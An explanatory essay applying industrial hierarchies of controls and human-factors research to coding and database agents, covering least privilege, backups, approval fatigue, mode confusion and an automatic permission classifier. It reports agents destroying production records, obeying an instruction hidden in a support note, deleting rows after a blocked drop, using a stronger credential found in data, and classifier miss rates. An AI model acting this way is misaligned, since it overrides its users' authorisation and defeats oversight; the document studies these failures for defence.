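Once the dental software company knows that a single password opens both its records and their backups, it could take the password away from the agent, put a program between the agent and the database, or add a sentence to the agent's instructions. The sentence would take a minute to write, while the other two changes might take a week. Safety engineers long ago developed advice for making such choices in factories and weapons. Most of it applies to agents, but a model's training doesn't fit neatly anywhere in it.

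### Two rankings of controls

Many workplaces use the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It ranks five types of control by how well they generally work. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. If that isn't possible, the employer should substitute something safer, such as plant-based printing ink for solvent-based ink. Next come engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, and then administrative controls, such as training and job rotation. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

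NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls highest because they need little human effort to keep working. A respirator protects a worker from a solvent only if she wears it correctly every time, while removing the solvent protects her whatever she does. Elimination and substitution are the hardest controls to add to an existing process, though they may be the cheapest at the design stage.

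The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, contains a similar list for military systems, called the design order of precedence. Designers should eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. If they can't, they should alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add engineered features that interrupt an accident, then add warning devices. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and designers should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. The standard reserves its lowest probability level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist, so training and warnings cannot bring a hazard to that level.

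The Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) is the current edition of the system safety standard. According to *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an AcqNotes web page on defence purchasing, programmes must assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence through the same process as other hazards.

Both rankings allow for practical constraints. The Department of Defense applies its ranking within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, tells employers in its guidance *Hazard Prevention and Control* to consider a control's feasibility as well as its effectiveness.

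### The same levels for an agent

For the maintenance agent, the military list might translate like this:

| Level | Example | What its success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | The agent has no production credential, and a person applies changes to production | No other credential lying within the agent's reach |
| Alter the design | A tool with a few fixed operations replaces the shell | How much harm those operations can do |
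| Add engineered features | Database permissions, a sandbox, a delay before deletions take effect | Correct settings, and somebody noticing a deletion during the delay |
| Warn | The harness adds a note that a command will reach production | The model or the developer acting on the note |
| Instruct | A rule in the prompt, or a company policy on what developers may ask the agent to do | The model or the developer following it |

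Taking the credential away eliminates the hazard of an agent session deleting the records. But the developer who now applies the changes could make the same mistake with the same password, so the company has moved part of the hazard to the developer.

Replacing the shell with single-purpose tools is often a better compromise. If a tool only runs the tests, adds a column or moves records between tables, an analyst can list everything it might do. NIOSH advises employers to check a substitute for new risks. The migration tool, for example, may drop a column that nobody mentioned.

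Delaying a deletion gives people time to cancel it, as Railway's customers now can after the PocketOS accident. Backups also reduce the damage from a bad command without preventing the command itself. A backup that runs automatically is closer to an engineered feature than to protective equipment because it needs no daily effort from the people it protects, though, like protective equipment, it helps only once something has gone wrong.

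The occupational labels can mislead here because NIOSH lists limiting access to a dangerous area as an administrative control, whether a locked door or a sign on the door limits it. For an agent, a permission that the database enforces is like the locked door, and a rule in the prompt is like the sign. Warnings are harder to judge because, in experiments by Wang and colleagues, they nearly eliminated the harm for one model but were much less effective for the others.

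### Where a model's training belongs

Trained behaviour could sit near either end of these lists. A company that rents a well-behaved model has already done much of the safety work if that behaviour counts as design, but very little if it counts as instruction.

The case for treating a model's dispositions as part of the design is that the supplier fixes them before the customer runs the model, much as a manufacturer chooses the steel for a tank. Every copy has the same weights and needs no refresher training. Switching to a model that seldom issues destructive commands is close to what NIOSH calls substitution. The choice of model can make a large difference. The nine models that Bisconti and colleagues ran in the same harness differed more than fourfold in how often they made unsafe changes.

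Training a model can be classed as instruction because the trained model can still issue the command. Switching to a different ink can remove a solvent from a workshop, but switching to a different model leaves the password and the delete command in place. Whether harm follows depends on how the model responds to its context each time, and compaction may have shortened that context or an attacker may have written part of it. Training workers is unreliable for similar reasons, but models are worse in one respect. Sessions of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas employees who took the same course will make different ones and may catch each other's.

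The military standard also has separate rules for software, which would treat the model as something to control. The Department of Defense accepts that engineers can't estimate software's failure probability from historical data as they do for hardware. Instead, engineers grade software by how severe an accident could be and how much authority the software has. Software in the highest category of authority controls something dangerous with no opportunity for anyone to intervene. In the second category, independent safety mechanisms have time to act. In the third, someone or something else must complete each command, and redundant safeguards cover each hazardous condition.

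If the maintenance agent drops a column and a dentist misses an allergy as a result, a patient could die, so the hazard has the highest severity. If the model can drop that column unsupervised, engineers would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth. Because nobody can review a model's weights as they would review code, the programme's manager would have to record the software's contribution to the risk as high and decide whether to fund the missing work or formally accept the risk. If something else has to complete the model's commands, and there are redundant safeguards, engineers no longer have to analyse the code. A company following this standard would therefore have a strong reason to reduce the model's authority, however well the supplier had trained it.

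Model choice and prompts seem best placed at different levels of the hierarchy of controls. Choosing a model is a design alteration, because it changes how often dangerous commands occur and the company can measure the change, but it never eliminates the hazard. Prompts and rule files are instructions and belong at the bottom. Where an accident could kill someone or ruin the company, neither model choice nor instructions should be the only control.

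### Authority beyond the mandate

Elimination is easiest for powers that the agent has but doesn't need. To find them, a company has to compare what it asked the agent to do with what the agent can do. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, call these the mandate and the effective authority. The mandate is what people have authorised, as shown by instructions, tickets, policies and agreed exceptions. The effective authority is everything the agent can cause with its tools, credentials and network access, minus whatever the enforced controls reliably block. A gap between the two won't appear in CVE, the public catalogue of defects in software products, because every product involved may work exactly as documented.

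The example comes from a real, unnamed team. Three developers had turned off per-command approval in their coding agents because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE commands, which delete a whole table, against production. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them. The organisation did not treat the commands as incidents because the work was authorised and no production data was lost.

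But nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from a customer table before the commands ran. The team already had a hazard much like H-1, and two harmless commands happened to reveal it. An alert for DROP TABLE wouldn't remove that hazard, because an agent with the same permissions might next run a mass update or change the servers. Salomon and colleagues recommend read-only access to production by default, temporary extra access when a task requires it, and separate authorisation before any change to a production database's structure. To confirm the fix, the team would have to attempt the command from every affected set-up and check that it is refused or held for approval.

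The case shows how such gaps arise but not how common they are, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge. They work for a security company and keep the underlying records confidential. The comparison is also difficult because people seldom write a mandate down. Salomon and colleagues allow the evidence about an action to support it, contradict it or leave its status unknown, and they want somebody to review the unknown cases.

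### An experiment with 22 scripted mistakes

Kaya and colleagues tested how much filters, backups and narrower permissions limit the damage once an agent makes a mistake in a database. They also compared the damage with what the agents reported. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first layer, which involved no language model, a script applied 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating every row, to four relational databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). It repeated them under five permission settings, where the database offered them. One setting used the identity from the supplier's quick-start guide, which is often all-powerful. Another, least privilege, followed the suppliers' advice for an application that only reads and writes data, so it could not change the databases' structure. Two more kept the powerful identity but added a denylist, which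 is a filter that refuses statements matching forbidden patterns. One denylist was simple and the other stronger. The last setting combined least privilege with the stronger denylist.

Kaya and colleagues also compared having no prepared backup with having the suppliers' minimum backup arrangements. Every fiftieth record in the production data carried a protective mark. After each mistake, they tried to restore the data and then counted the marked records that were still missing or altered.

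Without any protection, almost every destructive mistake caused permanent loss on all four databases. Least privilege would have prevented 29 of the 53 losses on the three databases that have user accounts, the stronger denylist 38, and the two together 41. The totals matter less than the pattern:

| Type of mistake | Losses without protection | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the stronger denylist |
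|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or database | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Updating many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing the structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with someone else's credential | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cleaning up production instead of staging | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewording a command to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 |

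The denylist's lead is weak evidence in its favour because the same people wrote its rules and the list of mistakes in the same week. One rule, for instance, refuses any update that doesn't specify which rows to change, and neither of the mass updates on the list did. The differences in this layer were also not statistically significant in the study's tests. Least privilege prevented every structural change because it permits none, which would stop the maintenance agent from doing part of its job.

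Backups did best. Without one, 68 of the 80 applicable mistakes on the four databases caused permanent loss, while with the minimum backup arrangement, none did. This confirms that the documented procedures work, but under ideal conditions, since the backup was fresh and nobody had entered anything since. Restoring a SQLite file from a copy would lose every legitimate change made after the copy. On MySQL and MariaDB, one of the mistakes had created an account with full privileges, which survived the restoration, so an intruder could still use it after the data was recovered.

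### The same databases with a live agent

In the second layer, an agent received ordinary requests, most of which involved a hazard that the request didn't mention. One request was to free up space on a disk that was 95 per cent full. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials with six small models on nine databases. The main set consisted of 8,244 of these trials, with four of the models. They compared the default identity with least privilege, and used neither backups nor denylists in this layer.

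The next table shows how often the four main models caused permanent loss. "Any protected record" is the preregistered outcome. In 215 of the 392 out-of-the-box trials with a loss, though, the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table. In most of those trials, the agent had been asked to remove everything except five named tables, which didn't include the spare copy. After seeing the results, Kaya and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts only original records.

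| Database | Any protected record, out of the box | Any protected record, least privilege | Original records, out of the box | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
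| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | about 6% | – |

The agents working with Cassandra were no more careful than the others. They destroyed protected records in 14 per cent of out-of-the-box trials, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and restoring the snapshots undid all the damage. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default. The researchers tried to recover it within seconds, but an owner who noticed the loss the next morning would have been too late.

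The choice of model affected permanent loss about as much as the choice of database. By default, the rate of permanent loss ranged from 3.0 per cent for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. On Kafka and Valkey, the models failed most ordinary tasks but still caused about as much loss as on PostgreSQL, because a model can run a command that wipes everything without any knowledge of the data.

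Least privilege worked where it withheld the operation that did the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from a command that empties a whole database, as when agents wiped production instead of staging. Withholding that command ended the loss of original records. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, least privilege mainly protected things that were easy to drop, such as the spare table, and left the loss of original records almost unchanged. The agents could still delete and update rows, because nearly any application needs to. In a third to just over half of those losses, the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in a support note to delete all cancelled orders. In 8 of 36 pairs of trials of the disk-space task on MySQL, the database blocked an agent from dropping or emptying a table, and the agent then deleted rows from it. Some agents also found a more powerful credential in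 the data after a refusal and used it.

These results have serious limits. The models were small, open-weight and compressed to run on one laptop, and the study did not test commercial agents. Each database had only about a dozen distinct tasks, repeated with different wording and random seeds, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Under the strictest test, which counted each task once, least privilege made no statistically clear difference to original records on any database. Four of the seven registered hypotheses failed. Of the three that passed, one held for a single type of mistake and mostly by construction, another mainly confirmed that backups work, and the third depended on a flawed measure of attempted damage. No human independently checked the scoring program. The researchers disclose that they develop a database tool and sell a related product. The explanations for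 the losses are more reliable than the rates, because anyone can check a database's documentation to see which commands a permission allows.

### Do engineered controls always beat training?

Engineered controls have the advantage of working independently of the model. A database that blocks a command refuses every attempt to use it, whatever the model has read. The company can test the block without the model and keep it when the supplier replaces the model. Still, the rule "always prefer an engineered control" fails in several ways.

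Engineered controls can reduce an agent's usefulness by more than the added safety justifies. An agent without access to production can't apply the changes that the dental software company wants from it. NIOSH recommends engineering controls that don't make the work harder, probably partly because people get around the ones that do. The developers in Salomon and colleagues' case had switched off a real control because it slowed them down. But the loss of usefulness is sometimes small. On simple tasks such as marking an order as shipped, least privilege lowered the agents' success rate by at most 9 percentage points, although on three databases the models succeeded too rarely even with full access for any drop to show.

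A programmed control also needs a specification, and nobody can write one for every harm. Neither least privilege nor the denylist prevented the staging clean-up that ran on production, because the statements were ordinary deletions and the only mistake was running them on the wrong database. The company could give the agent separate credentials for staging, but only if it anticipates the problem. A well-trained model might catch a mistake that nobody anticipated, for example by detecting that a "test" database contains real names.

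When the harm comes through a permitted action, trained behaviour may be the only defence left. Least privilege did not protect the cancelled orders, but an agent that ignored the hidden instruction in the support note would. Agents on the four SQL databases followed that instruction in 35 to 48 per cent of trials once they had read the note, so these models were poor protection. Across all nine databases, the models' loss rates for original records ranged from 1.5 to 8.1 per cent in the default setup. On PostgreSQL, choosing a different model could plausibly have saved more records than narrowing the permissions did. But this comparison may overstate the benefit of training, since some models with low losses may simply have been worse at using the database.

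Instructions can work too. In one task, the user announced a code freeze and asked only how many orders customers had cancelled. No agent changed anything in 612 trials. But the request gave them no reason to do so, whereas Lemkin wanted to keep designing his app on Replit during the freeze.

Controls can also create hazards. The Department of Defense warns that a measure designed for one discipline may cause problems in another. A two-day delay on deletions would help if the maintenance agent deleted the wrong table, but if the agent tried to remove a copy of patient records from an exposed server, the delay would leave the copy there for two more days. Records could also leak from each backup. An agent whose command is refused may try a slower method that leaves a table half empty.

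The ranking therefore works best as an order in which to look for controls. Engineered controls should come first when the company can state the harm in terms a program can check and the agent doesn't need the power that could cause it. The case for them is strongest when attackers are likely, because an attacker can search for wording that gets past a model's training. Training and instructions have to cover the remaining harms, so their effectiveness is worth measuring even in a heavily restricted agent.

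### A procedure for the maintenance agent

An engineer can turn this into a series of questions about each power that the agent has:

1. Does the agent's work require this power? If it doesn't, remove it.
2. Could a narrower tool do the same work?
3. Can a program recognise the dangerous cases from facts it can verify?
4. Can the company undo the result with something the agent can't reach?
5. What harm is still possible, and how often does this model cause it in tests? If the harm is severe and the answer isn't good enough, a person should do the job.

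For each control she chooses, the engineer should also ask which legitimate work it blocks and which hazard it might create. The dental software company's answers might look like this:

| Power | Does the work require it? | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the backups | No | A separate password that the agent's server doesn't hold | Mistakes by the hosting firm |
| Running the tests on production | No | The test command always creates a temporary database | A fault in that command |
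| Clearing staging | Yes | A credential that works only on staging | Disruption to a colleague's demonstration |
| Adding a column to production | Yes | The migration tool holds the production password and accepts requests from the agent | Code that doesn't match the new structure |
| Dropping a column from production | Occasionally | The tool first confirms that a current copy exists | Time lost in restoring the copy |
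| Rewriting appointments in bulk | Occasionally | A trial run, a limit on the number of changes and a fresh backup | Wrong values that look plausible |

Most of the improvement comes from two changes. Moving the production password from the agent's server into the migration tool closes the route through the shell, provided the agent can't reach another copy. Giving the backups their own password means that one bad command can't destroy both the records and the backups. Neither change depends on which model the company rents. The developer should then try the forbidden commands from the agent's session, as Salomon and colleagues advise, and practise a full restoration that includes a check for unfamiliar accounts.

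The model's behaviour matters most in the last row of the table. Suppose the company changes how it stores times, and the agent writes a migration that moves every afternoon appointment by an hour. The migration drops nothing, so the rule about current copies doesn't block it. The practices may not notice until patients arrive at the wrong time, and by then restoring the backup would erase the bookings made since. A trial run would expose the error only if somebody compared the appointments before and after, and it would need real appointments, which must stay under production's protection. A program could make that comparison if the developer knew in advance what to look for. Otherwise the company depends on a model or a developer to check a few converted appointments and report that they look wrong.

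## Human operators: approval fatigue, mode confusion and automation surprises

Several of the controls chosen for the maintenance agent depend on the developer. She approves the riskier commands, checks a few converted appointments, and takes over when a migration goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined roles like hers for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. They have found that capable people do these jobs badly when the system's design makes the jobs hard to do well.

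### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators also stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time, a habit known as complacency. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

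Taking over from automation is even harder than monitoring it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. She is also likely to take over when something is wrong with the plant and the usual actions won't work. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once can't prepare this way. The systems that least often need manual intervention may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training.

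A permission prompt avoids part of the vigilance problem, because the agent waits until the developer answers. But she can answer without reading it, which is the same weakness the log has. She may also lose the skill to judge a migration if the agent writes all of them for two years. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have their skills. The same could happen in software, where most of today's supervisors learned by writing code themselves.

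### Mode errors and the Strasbourg crash

A machine has modes when the same input has different effects depending on a setting. Mode confusion occurs when the operator's process model contains the wrong setting, and a mode error is an action that would have been right in a different mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied both in airline pilots.

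The standard example of mode confusion is an Air Inter flight that hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The autopilot of the Airbus A320 could follow either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute. According to PlaneCrashInfo, the control panel displayed both in the same place, where "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees and "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The pilots' recorded conversation suggests that they intended a descent of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. A normal rate there was about 800 feet per minute, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*. The aircraft descended from 5,000 feet to 2,620, which takes about 43 seconds at 3,300 feet per minute.

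The French inquiry's final report, the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), did not conclusively establish the wrong-mode explanation, as the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* notes. A fault in the control panel remained possible. Popular accounts, including PlaneCrashInfo's, nevertheless treat the wrong mode as a fact. The inquiry did consider that the design of the controls could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

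Neither pilot had much experience with the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot 61, according to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents. As well as more training, the Commission of Investigation recommended changing the panel to show unambiguous units and repeating the target value on the main flight display, where pilots check the result of their selection.

Mode confusion often ends in an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews usually discovered their mistake when the aircraft behaved unexpectedly, for instance by flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they might have had too little time to recover. Sometimes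 the crew had entered the wrong command. In other cases the automation had changed mode by itself, following its internal logic. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change.

They conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Twenty years later, Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still called such surprises a significant safety concern. He described two rival explanations, one based on the individual's thinking and the other on how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. Roughly, an engineer who accepts the second explanation will redesign the cockpit instead of only retraining the pilot.

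### A dangerous command among the prompts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more suggestive of inattention to permission prompts, though people can reject a plan simply because they dislike it.

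Anthropic tested attention more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent). Auto mode, in which a language-model classifier reviews requests instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

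The testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify a new default, so the result needs independent confirmation. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers were not risking their own codebases, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent could partly reflect who was still answering prompts after the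 fiftieth, for example people who click quickly. The study measured only refusals of dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be due to chance, and these objections would have to be very strong to show that the testers were good reviewers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through.

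Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of damage to a production system, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so flagging harmless sessions more readily in one mode would change the comparison without any change in the risk to users.

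### Why rare dangers overwhelm a reviewer

Suppose, for illustration, that the maintenance agent makes 100 requests on each of 250 working days a year and that one in a thousand is dangerous. The developer will then see 25,000 requests a year, including 25 dangerous ones. If she spends 30 seconds on each, she will spend 50 minutes a day reading requests, and she will read for more than eight hours, on average, between dangerous ones.

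Suppose also that she is very good at it. She stops 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops only 2 per cent of the safe ones. The share of her refusals that are justified is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of those that she stops, and f the share of safe requests that she stops. With p = 0.001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the result is 4.3 per cent. She refuses about 522 requests a year, and some 500 of these refusals interrupt harmless work. Her own experience will teach her that her suspicions are nearly always wrong, so it would be natural for her to relax.

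If the operator is only as vigilant as Anthropic's testers, she will stop 3 or 4 of the 25 dangerous requests and let the other 21 or 22 run. Telling her to concentrate won't help much until somebody reduces the number of safe requests that reach her.

### How much an automatic classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to reduce that number. In auto mode, the agent can use read-only tools and edit files inside the project without review. Most other requests, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither those explanations nor text on a malicious web page can persuade it directly. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged requests. If the classifier blocks a request,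 the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.

Published estimates of how much it misses vary enormously:

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, all actions | 142 | 81% |
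| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |

The last two rows come from outside Anthropic. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but often vague about its limits, such as a request to clean up stale jobs on a shared computer cluster. Fixed rules defined which jobs, code branches or files the user had authorised the agent to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

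This is consistent with the 89 per cent from the tester study, because the dangerous actions were of a different kind. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous whatever the task. In the ambiguous tasks, cancelling a colleague's job differs from cancelling the user's own only by a number in the job's name, so the classifier has to infer what the user meant. Many of the actions also never reached the classifier, because the agent edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects when the expected command was unavailable. These edits made up 51 of the 115 misses. One family of tasks, cleaning up stored files, accounts for 78 of the misses, and without it the share missed falls to 64 per cent.

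Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Their test ran in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. Their test also had no human reviewers, who might have missed the same actions. Anthropic's figure rests on about 9 misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

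These rates are only a rough guide to the risk that the dental software company would face. The low rates are more relevant if the agent is about to upload patient records to a public website. If the developer asks it to "remove the old test practices" and some real practices have similar names, the company should expect a rate closer to the high ones.

Results differ again in tests against deliberate attackers. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so this test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier adds. In a separate Apollo Research exercise using attacks designed to get past the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12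 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison doubted that any version could stop a package whose instructions tell users to start by running an innocent-looking helper that secretly sends data out, and then run the tests.

### Which mode is the agent in?

Coding agents have modes in the same sense as the A320's autopilot. *Metis* (2026), which describes a program that checks agents' tool calls, writes the decision on a request as

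d(u, σ) ∈ {allow, ask, deny},

where u is the request and σ is the state of the session, including its mode. The same request to run a migration can therefore run at once, wait for the developer or fail, depending on a setting she may have forgotten. When no prompt appears, she has to know the mode to interpret the silence:

| Mode | What it means when no prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual | The agent is only reading, or one of the user's rules already allows the command |
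| Plan | The agent is preparing a plan and changing nothing |
| Auto | The classifier has allowed the request, or never received it |
| Bypass | Little or nothing has checked the request |

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Users received a notice, but someone who dismissed it and still expected prompts could take the absence of prompts to mean that the agent had done nothing risky. A changed default also deserves review as a change to the system. Defaults can also differ depending on how the agent is started. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto later became the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while sessions started by scripts, and those in the configuration for American health data, begin in manual mode.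 Two developers at a dental software company could easily have different defaults without realising it.

Claude Code can also leave auto mode without the developer choosing to. After three blocked requests in a row, or twenty in a session, it falls back to manual approval. This limit is sensible, but it is an indirect mode change. A developer who may have approved nothing for hours now has to judge requests from an agent that has repeatedly been blocked. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the process ends instead.

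Switching to manual mode can reduce checking. Auto mode suspends broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let commands skip the classifier. These rules apply again when the user selects another mode. In June 2026, 43 per cent of active command-line users had such rules, according to Anthropic. If a developer with the Python rule switches to manual mode to be careful, Python scripts will run without review.

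An agent can also delegate work to a subagent, a second session with its own instructions and tools. A developer might give a subagent a stricter mode so that it can inspect the database but not change it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that a parent session in auto mode overrides the subagent's own setting. The developer's file would then still show a restriction that no longer applied. Delegation also makes it harder to tell what the user authorised, because the subagent receives the parent's instruction instead of the user's message. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the parent hands over work and again when the subagent returns its results, although the second check can only add a warning.

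### Surprises after a long run

Unattended runs combine all three conditions that Woods and Sarter identified. The agent takes hundreds of actions after a single instruction, its user has only a rough idea of how it chooses them, and nobody reads the log while it runs. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the finished work in the morning. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Otherwise the researchers would probably have found out when their jobs disappeared. Late discovery matters because some remedies expire and others become harder to use once people have entered new data. ClickHouse, for example,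 keeps a copy of a dropped table for eight minutes.

People have to process more information as a situation becomes more unusual and urgent, and a clumsy interface adds to that load when they are least able to handle it. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. Summer Yue was in this position while OpenClaw was deleting her emails.

The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. An autopilot follows fixed rules that a pilot could in principle learn, but no amount of training will let a developer predict exactly what a language model will do next. However, the developer can usually stop the agent and think, while a pilot has to keep the aircraft flying. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and does little harm. Most coding sessions meet that condition, but a session in the middle of a migration that is moving records between tables does not.

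### Designing the developer's part

A filter can reduce the number of requests that reach a person and raise the proportion that are dangerous. Suppose the company sends the developer only the requests that a classifier would block, and the classifier blocks 83 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.4 per cent of safe ones, as in Anthropic's tests on its own staff's work. She will then read about 121 of the 25,000 requests in the earlier example each year, or one every second working day. About one in six will be dangerous, which gives her a reason to read them.

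However, nobody reviews the requests that the filter lets through. In this example, 4 dangerous requests a year would run unseen, or 20 if the filter missed 81 per cent of them. A rule that always requires approval before a migration drops a column with no other copy would catch some of these, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The developer will also get less practice at reviewing requests and know less about what the agent has been doing. An employer might try to keep her alert by planting fake dangerous requests, but Bainbridge advises against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators will stop trusting it.

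**Approval of plans.** A plan lets the developer judge the purpose of twenty commands at once, before any runs, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But nobody seems to have inserted dangerous steps into plans to see how many reviewers would find them. A plan also can't include facts the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as a staging address that now leads to production. Approval of a vague plan may later count as consent to a step the developer never considered, which is the mistake behind most of the classifier's misses. The plan should therefore name the databases and the irreversible steps, and the harness should ask again if the agent departs from it. Writing and reading such a plan takes time that a small bug fix may not justify.

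The text of a command may reveal little about what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs "make migrate" at the user's request, but the script behind the command also drops three database tables. The paper's system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with no network connection, and then runs the command there. It produces a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares the report with the task and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. In the example, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part.

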